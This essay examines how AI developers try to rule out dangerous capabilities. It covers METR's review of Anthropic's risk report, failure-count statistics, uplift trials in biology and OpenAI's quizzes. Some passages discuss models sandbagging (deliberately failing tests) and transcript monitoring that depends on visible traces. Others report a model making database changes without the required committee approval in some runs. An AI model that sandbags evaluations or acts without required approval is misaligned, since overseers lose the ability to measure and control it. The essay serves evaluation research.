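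In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers automated research. METR also wrote an updated version that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. That version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), identifies a basic flaw in the survey's main question. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 1%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

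The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and its opening line described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs on ruling ASL-4 in or out. The main question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated both the wording and the follow-up as minor problems, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard. But the follow-up deserves more weight. Anthropic contacted only people whose answers suggested danger and did not ask any who had underestimated the model to reconsider, so the follow-up could remove alarming answers but not add any.

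One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no", and it dropped the objection from the updated version only because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. A more accurate summary would be that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Writing about a survey of its own, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, and warned that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

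METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. This was a sensible way to reach a judgment in May, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't draw on months of public use. METR was also not fully independent, since Anthropic could veto publication of its reviews.

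In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for making such decisions had broken down.

Anthropic had partly prepared for this problem. With Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, written to the standard its policy sets for models above the research threshold. It could then comply with the policy without relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities." In effect, Anthropic treated Opus 4.6 as above the threshold for this one requirement, while maintaining that the model was below it.

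### From replacing researchers to doubling the pace

METR also doubted that Anthropic had asked the right question, because ruling out full automation of research would not rule out the danger. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, the systems would not have fully replaced the researchers. But progress could still speed up enormously, increasing the risks that Anthropic was worried about.

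Anthropic's later documents focus more on how much AI speeds up research. The criterion in its August 2026 risk report was "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in the essay *AI hallucinating misleading information*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, adds that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Anthropic still called the risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before.

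Its system cards then began to give estimates close to the threshold. In a later post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) cites estimates of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from the card for a model in the smaller Haiku series.

On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The company's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The interval includes 2, so this measure alone can't show whether the rate had doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took the findings to mean that Anthropic had probably already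 crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't easily check her reading, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

These findings show that a rule-out can quickly stop being useful. Within nine months, the dispute had moved from whether Anthropic had adequate evidence of safety to whether it had already crossed a threshold. The findings don't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, because the acceleration came from the company's newer, unreleased models.

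### Why failing a test may not mean inability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, question the assumption in Righetti's argument that failure on a test is reassuring. When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, which gives them a lower bound on its ability. If it fails, they know only that it didn't succeed under the conditions of the test. They need several assumptions to turn that failure into an upper bound, which is a limit the model's ability does not exceed.

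Ruling out a capability requires assuming that elicitation has drawn out the model's full ability, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether it has. They cite tests on buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than a section of memory can hold. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them given several attempts. A developer who trusted the original score would have ruled out an ability that the model already had. Models can also learn from material they receive during use, so a model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might still learn what it lacks.

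How much this matters depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at getting results from the model. They can use versions without safety training and train a model specifically for the dangerous task, so they can probably outperform amateurs. They may not outperform a state with specialised staff, and they lose much of their advantage if someone steals the model's weights. If the worry is that a model might pursue harmful aims of its own, outperforming human attackers is not enough, because the model might use abilities that no tester has found.

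Testers must also assume that the model is not sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. A model might recognise a hacking test and deliberately fail it. Further training may bring out the hidden ability if testers have examples of success to train on, but they have none for superhuman abilities. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by having another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate error, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. This method depends on sandbagging leaving visible traces in the transcripts.

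Finally, the test tasks have to represent the real activity. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set. But attackers aren't limited to the tasks in the test. They may find an easier route than the one tested, or exploit a weakness that the testers never considered.

Ruling out a capability can still be useful despite these serious difficulties, because a standard of proof need not demand certainty. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess the misuse risk of an existing model with enough effort, though they think current evaluations fall well short. A test is also much more reassuring when the model fails badly than when it only just fails. If skilled testers with good tools can't get a model to complete even the simple parts of a task, an amateur is unlikely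 to get it to complete the whole.

### What can still support a rule-out

Developers can learn more from a low score by comparing the model with an earlier one. Suppose people have used an earlier model widely for a year without any sign of a dangerous ability. If a new model gets similar scores under the same conditions, the two probably have similar limits, even if the tests didn't draw out everything either model could do. Anthropic made such a comparison in 2025 when it ruled out the higher biological threshold for Opus 4. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks and creative biology questions, and could not complete them consistently even with specialised tools. The comparison is weaker if the new model benefits more from better scaffolding. A developer that compares each model only with the last one can also miss a gradual rise in ability, as OpenAI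 argued about ChatGPT agent.

Several tests can also support a rule-out better than one if they have different weaknesses, as question sets, expert judgment and trials with novices do. Suppose each of three tests would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. If the errors have a common cause, such as poor scaffolding or sandbagging, the figure could stay close to 20%. Developers therefore gain more from having outside testers try different methods than from adding another similar question set.

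Both approaches work best for models well below a threshold. As models approach it, developers have fewer harmless models of similar ability to compare them with, and more tests give mixed results. Once developers can no longer show that a model can't cause serious harm, they have to rely on safeguards that make the harm unlikely even if the model is capable of it.

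## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent?

A model that fails a task 20 times in a row might still succeed on the next attempt. No number of failures can show that its success rate is zero, but testers can show that the rate is below a chosen limit. If the attempts are independent, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 consecutive failures. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

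### How the null hypothesis places the burden

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data make it implausible. The tester calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is 5% or less. Otherwise the null hypothesis stands, although the test has not confirmed it. Whoever wants to overturn it therefore bears the burden of persuasion, and the 5% limit acts as the standard of proof.

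Claude Opus 4's 46 attempts at finding duplicates, with a rule-out threshold of 20%, show how much the choice of starting hypothesis matters. A tester who starts from the hypothesis that the true pass rate is at most 20% has to prove that the model is above the threshold, while one who starts from at least 20% has to prove that it is below. If the attempts are independent, the possible results fall into three groups.

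| Passes in 46 attempts | Null hypothesis: rate is at most 20% | Null hypothesis: rate is at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Stands | Rejected |
| 5 to 14 | Stands | Stands |
| 15 or more | Rejected | Stands |

A model with 10 passes would count as below the threshold under the first hypothesis and above it under the second. Opus 4 passed 15 times, just enough to show a rate above 20%. The table also shows that a model can score below the threshold without this being enough to show that its true rate is below it. Seven passes would be a rate of 15%, but a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would pass seven times or fewer 27% of the time.

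Engineers already use the stricter starting point for ordinary reliability problems. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) considers how early a reasoning model can stop thinking without losing too many correct answers. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe, meaning its rate of lost answers exceeds an agreed level. The engineers certify the setting only if they observe so few lost answers that the result would be unlikely if the true rate were at that level.

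### The limit after zero successes

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p₀. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p₀, and it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p₀)^n. To reject the hypothesis that the success rate is at least p₀, the tester needs enough failures that

(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀). For a rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 failures. A run of 299 failures would be even less likely at any higher true rate, so the calculation covers every rate from 1% upwards.

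After n straight failures, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small rates, ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀. Thirty straight failures exclude success rates above about 10%, and 300 exclude rates above about 1%. Even if Opus 4 had failed all 46 attempts at finding duplicates, the tester could have excluded only pass rates above 6.3%.

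The 95% describes the test rather than any particular model. If testers applied the test to many models with a true success rate of exactly 1%, about 5% would pass, and each pass would be a false negative. The chance that a model that passes is safe also depends on how likely it was to be dangerous before the test, so it need not be 95%.

Researchers can observe no failures and still be unable to rule out a problem. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examined whether an offline policy would change the verdicts in tests of programming agents. None of the 281 solutions that the researchers could evaluate lost its verdict, so they found no support for their hypothesis that the policy causes losses. They nevertheless wrote that the result "gives no safety assurance". If 11 unresolved solutions were counted as losses, the weighted loss rate would be 3.90%, above the study's 3% mark.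 Testing a further set of 91 tasks could not have settled the matter, because even with no losses the upper limit on the loss rate would have been 3.24%.

### The price of a strict test

The 299-trial test is strict enough to make false negatives rare, so it produces many false positives. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of recording no successes in 299 attempts (0.995^299), so the test fails to clear it 78% of the time. The test's statistical power is the probability that it clears a model that really is below the limit. That power reaches 80% only if the model's true success rate is about 0.075% or lower, less than a tenth of the limit.

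Testers can increase the power by allowing a few successes and running more trials. If they allow one, they have to count two ways of passing, no successes or exactly one:

(1 − p₀)^n + n p₀ (1 − p₀)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 1%, the smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The chance of wrongly clearing a model at the limit is then just under 5%, and safer models pass more often.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed to exclude 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
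|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

The tester must choose the number of trials and the number of successes allowed before starting. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials, sees one success, and then extends the test to 473 trials in the hope of seeing no more. A model with a true success rate of 1% now has two opportunities to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. A regulator who saw only the final result, one success in 473 trials, could not tell that the developer had extended the test.

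### Stopping early and testing for many capabilities

A sequential test lets a tester check results during testing without raising the error rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive such a test for dangerous capabilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They also derive exact tests for small samples, which start from the hypothesis that the success rate is too high. Their sequential method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

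The sequential probability ratio test compares two possible success rates, such as 1%, which would be too dangerous, and 0.1%, which would be acceptable. After each attempt, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at 1% than at 0.1%. Each failure lowers this ratio by about 0.9%, and each success multiplies it by 10. The tester clears the model if the ratio falls to 1/20, refuses to clear it if the ratio reaches 20, and otherwise keeps testing.

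A model that never succeeds passes this test after 332 attempts, and each success delays a pass by about 255 attempts. For a model with a true success rate of 0.1%, the test reaches a decision after roughly 420 attempts on average. That is about a third fewer than the 628 a fixed-size test would need to give the same model at least a 95% chance of passing, but the fixed-size test is large to begin with. No sequential method can exclude a 1% success rate with 95% confidence after only 100 straight failures, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time.

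The number of failures needed also depends on the statistical method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that holds at every sample size, so testers can stop at any point. The bound was designed for chatbots' factual errors, which can be common. If every attempt failed, its formula would require about 32,000 attempts to rule out a 1% success rate, because it doesn't account for the low variance of rare events.

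Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities, and each test could give a false negative. If a model were exactly at the limit for 10 unrelated capabilities, and each had a separate 5% test, there would be a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections to this problem. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the 10 tests must meet a 0.5% error limit. For each capability, ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 consecutive failures instead of 299. The Simes correction ranks the p-values and applies a less strict limit to the larger ones.

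A developer needs to correct for testing 10 capabilities if it will drop the safeguards for each one it rules out. It doesn't need to if it will release the model with ordinary safeguards only after ruling out all 10, because a model with any dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability. However, requiring a model to pass all 10 tests reduces statistical power. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% for every capability has a 74% chance of passing each 299-trial test but only a 5% chance of passing all 10.

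Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published data. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were too small to support the claim at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy statements. How serious this is depends partly on how they read those statements, because they had to turn phrases such as "significantly help" into success rates before calculating anything. A developer could dispute their choice of rate, but would then have to state its own.

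### Limiting one model's rate and comparing two

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. This takes far more data than showing that a single model's rate is below a limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the difference for sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. These prompts measure behaviour rather than knowledge, but the same statistics apply to a model attempting a task.

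A test suite can be too small to show that a model has improved but large enough to show that its harm rate is under 1%. Kaur simulated how often eight widely used suites would detect a drop in harmful answers from 1% of prompts in one model to 0.5% in its successor. The detection rate ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Detecting the drop 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. But 299 prompts with no harmful answer are enough to exclude a 1% rate for one model, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

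None of the eight can do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would produce no harmful responses on AdvBench, a popular suite of 520 prompts, 59.4% of the time.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on AdvBench is about 14 times more probable at the lower rate, so it reduces the chance that the model has the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces that chance only to about 44%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which a single result of an evaluation can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, and a lower rate that is again half the higher one, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that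 rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

The number of prompts needed also depends on how bad a false negative would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a test with no harmful responses has to cut the odds that it is unsafe a hundredfold. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one has half that rate. With the safe rate still at half the unsafe one, it takes 9,204 prompts for an unsafe rate of 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Kaur concludes that where the harm may be extremely rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological weapons falls in this category, because nobody has measured the relevant rates well.

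Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert running a campaign of many attempts would get dangerous help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 prompts to do the same. If the expert would also succeed against 85% of harmless models, a failure would cut the odds only by a factor of 1.5. These percentages are invented, and laboratories rarely report the real ones. To estimate the success rate against dangerous models, they would have to run the same campaign on a model known to have the capability. They must also count the campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the expert chooses each prompt in light of the last answer.

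Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs, but readers can check its main results themselves. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the textbook formula for comparing two proportions gives almost exactly the paper's figure of 3,679 prompts. The comparison of test suites deserves less weight because it relies on assumed harm rates and the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test whether models refuse too much, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

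Kaur states that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer. The claim is easy to misread because both results are evidence for a lower rate, and so for safety. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers.

### When the attempts are not independent

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test with 299 prompts then gives about as much information as 88 independent ones, and if no attempt succeeds, it rules out success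 rates above roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the binomial formula is only an approximation.

Companies rarely publish enough information to make even this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases about half the responses were bad. Readers could work out the rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary look at nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

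A model can also behave differently across runs of the same task. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave nine models 20 tasks in a simulated company's database and checked after each run whether the model had made a harmful change outside its instructions. In one task, the model was supposed to wait for a committee's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor who ran the task once would have an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of catching the problem.

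Across the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage at least once during development of the test, a single run missed the problem 80% of the time. In the confirmatory set, a single run missed it 57.5% of the time, but that set had only five such combinations, fewer than the minimum Khurdi had set in advance. This is another single-author preprint, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that no task caused damage on every run. Khurdi studied accidents, not dangerous knowledge, but a developer that gives a model one attempt at each task can likewise miss a capability that doesn't appear on every run.

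A developer with a budget of 300 attempts has to choose between many tasks and many repetitions. Trying 300 different tasks once each gives the best estimate of the average success rate. Trying 10 tasks 30 times each is better for finding out whether the model can ever do a particular task. For dangerous capabilities, knowing whether the model can ever do a task often matters more than knowing its average success rate, because an attacker needs only one route that works. The average can hide that route, since a model that always succeeds at one of 300 tasks and never at the others has an average success rate of only 0.33%.

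Statistical models that allow for differences in difficulty can help testers estimate uncertainty. NIST, the U.S. standards institute, found that one family, generalised linear mixed models, did this more efficiently than simple averages and gave similar accuracy scores. These models require more assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

### Repeated attacks and unrealistic tasks

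An attacker may have many more attempts than the tester. A model with a 0.5% success rate is below a 1% limit, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 63%. To keep an attacker's chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.005%. A tester would need to see about 58,000 straight failures to rule out a higher rate.

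The tester therefore has to start from the number of attempts an attacker could make and use it to set the limit on the chance of success per attempt. OpenAI allowed for some repetition by counting a simulated network attack as completed if GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance per attempt would meet that standard 56% of the time. Retrying also matters more in some fields than others. A hacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may need weeks to discover that a step was wrong and can't easily test a thousand versions.

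More trials don't help if the test tasks are unlike the real activity. Kaur argues mathematically that if a harmful behaviour appears only on a kind of request that is rare in the test and common in real use, a clean result sets no limit on how often it will happen in practice. When Kaur compared two popular test suites with 9,089 real requests to chatbots, the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But most of those requests came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how close the tests are to what attackers ask.

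For the most dangerous activities, some of this gap is deliberate. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, notes that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or classified networks, and shouldn't try to, given recent failures to contain models during testing. Testers have to use a substitute task and extrapolate from the results. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats this extrapolation as a separate step from measuring the model's performance on the substitute. The binomial formulas cover only the measurement, not the chance that the substitute was badly chosen or that poor elicitation held the model back.

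*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. When the tasks come from several environments, the number of tests required depends on a measure of how much the environments differ. This result helps if testers can describe the whole family in advance, but it is hard to describe everything an attacker might try. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

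That conclusion does not apply to a test of a step that every workable attack requires. A model can't complete the attack more often than it completes the step, so an upper limit on its success rate at the step also limits its success rate at the attack. This argument fails if an attacker already knows how to do the step or can avoid it. A developer relying on 299 failures therefore has to show that the attacker would need the model's help with the failed task.

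## What does a trial with people show when it finds no effect?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result is also compatible with the models having more than doubled people's chances of success.

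### Why a non-significant result proves little

Most trials start from the null hypothesis that the model makes no difference, and researchers who can't reject it report "no significant difference". That result may mean that the model makes no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. A trial with two people in each group would rarely find a significant difference, even if the model were very dangerous. If regulators accepted such results as proof of safety, developers would have a reason to keep their trials small.

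A table in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public studies of whether language models help people with harmful tasks. Six found no significant effect, and the table gives no uplift figure for four of those six. One of the four had 24 participants in groups of eight. Without a figure, readers can't tell whether the model made little difference or whether the researchers saw a large difference among too few people for it to be significant.

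A confidence interval is more informative than a bare report of no effect. It gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so readers can see whether that range includes a dangerous one.

### How to show that an effect is small

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting hypothesis by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter. The researchers first fix a margin, the range of effects they consider too small to matter. They then test two hypotheses, that the effect is at or above the top of this range and that it is at or below the bottom, using a one-sided test for each. If the data reject both, the researchers can conclude that the effect lies inside the margin. With a 5% error limit on each test, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. A stricter version uses the 95% interval, which limits the error to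 2.5% on each test.

For dangerous capabilities, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the danger is that a model makes attackers more competent. One of the two tests is therefore enough. Statisticians call it a non-inferiority test, because medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set amount. With AI, the developer has to show that uplift is below the margin. A small, noisy trial gives a wide interval and fails to clear the model, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

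The invented intervals below show how the two questions can have different answers. The margin is 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic judged acceptable for Claude Opus 4.

| Interval for the uplift ratio | Is there any uplift? | Is the uplift below 2.8? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 4.0 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | Not shown | Yes |
| 1.2 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 to 3.9 | Yes | Not shown |
| 3.1 to 4.9 | Yes | No |

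The first two trials would both find "no significant difference", but only the second gives grounds for releasing the model with ordinary safeguards. The third also gives those grounds, even though it finds a significant effect.

The margin is the largest uplift that people would accept without stricter safeguards, so statistics can't supply it. It depends on how many attackers there might be, how much harm each could do and what the safeguards cost. A developer benefits from a generous margin, so a regulator or another body that answers to the public should choose it and publish it before anyone collects data. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set uplift ratios that trigger mandatory review. In 2025 Anthropic had to choose its own margin. It derived the figure of 2.8 from an analysis of threats, but acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world,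 and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

### The missing interval in Anthropic's trial

Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 without a confidence interval. Readers can estimate one from the average scores, which were 25% ± 13% without a model and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, but neither the text nor the figure's caption explains what "±" means. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores varied, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average.

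Suppose it is the standard deviation, and each group had nine people, the middle of the range that Anthropic gave. The standard error of each average is then 13/√9, or 4.3 percentage points. That is 6.9% of the Opus 4 average and 17.3% of the control average. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(0.069² + 0.173²) = 0.186.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.365, and e^0.365 is 1.44. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by 1.44 gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 3.6. If "±13%" is already the half-width of a 95% interval, the same method gives a factor of 1.75 and a wider range. The same calculation can be applied to Sonnet 4's average of 42% ± 11%.

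| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 (2.53 times) | Sonnet 4 (1.70 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

These are approximations, and exact intervals for such small groups would probably be somewhat wider. On both readings, the upper limit for Opus 4 is well above 2.8, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable uplift. Even on the first reading, a trial that found the same ratio would have needed more than 100 people per group to bring the upper limit below 2.8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, whose average was low, so adding people to that group would have reduced the uncertainty most.

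Sonnet 4 is a closer case. The trial clears it if "±" is a standard deviation but not if it is a half-width. With a half-width, the upper end of a 90% interval would still be just under 2.8, so the model would pass with a 5% error limit and fail with 2.5%. Vaccaro and colleagues list the Sonnet 4 result as not significant, which fits the half-width reading because that interval includes 1, but they may only have seen that the error bars overlapped. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by stating what "±" means. As it stands, Anthropic needed its other evidence about Sonnet 4, which included the opinion of Deloitte's specialists.

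### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, had called in 2024 for a trial in which novices would try to make a relatively harmless virus. The participants, mostly undergraduates, received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no training in laboratory technique. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how to do it, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

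The main sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. All three were completed by 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or multiplying them by two and a half.

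The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, and they chose group sizes that would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the success rates they saw, they estimated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial did not rule out even the effect it was designed to detect, a ratio of 2.15, which lies inside the final interval.

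The trial's upper limit of 2.62 is below Anthropic's 2.8, but the trial should not be treated as passing that test. There were only nine successes in total, so the limit is sensitive to small changes in the data or the method. A simpler textbook formula gives 2.83, and one more success in the AI group would have raised that to about 3.3. Anthropic also chose 2.8 for scores on a written plan, and the same ratio may not be acceptable for the chance of completing the laboratory work.

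Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in the study, including pipetting and measuring RNA, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. Under the same model, the probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

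Other results also suggest a modest benefit, so a small effect seems more likely than none. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The p-value for the difference in success was 0.059. It fell to 0.025 when the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but attendance could depend on which group someone was in.

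The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied an average novice's success on such tasks by much more than 2.6, but it doesn't exclude a doubling. The figure of 1.4 applies to a single task, and small gains can add up over a project with many steps. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and a model might help more or less with that work. They may not have got the most out of the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

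### OpenAI's quizzes

OpenAI ran a trial with people before it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes on producing the biological agents abrin and anthrax. They could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. The averages below come with 95% confidence intervals.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | p-value |
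|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) | 0.95 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) | 0.99 |

The p-values are so high because OpenAI tested whether the effect was larger than a benchmark it had set, rather than whether there was any difference at all. The benchmark was a Cohen's d of 0.6, where Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. OpenAI found no sign that the effect was larger than that and concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

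The test starts from the wrong hypothesis for that conclusion, because failing to show that an effect is above 0.6 doesn't show that it is below 0.6. The results still come close to supporting the claim. A one-sided p-value of 0.95 corresponds to about 0.05 in the other direction, and 0.99 to about 0.01. The anthrax result therefore rules out an effect of 0.6 or more, and the abrin result is borderline. If OpenAI had run a non-inferiority test, it could have made almost the same claim on a sound basis.

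The benchmark is harder to defend. OpenAI didn't explain why a gain of less than 0.6 standard deviations would be safe, and the figure has no obvious connection with the risk of an attack. A margin also has to suit the test, so Anthropic's margin of 2.8 times wouldn't have worked here. People without the agent averaged 44.7% on the abrin quiz, so even perfect scores in the other group would have been an uplift of only 2.2 times.

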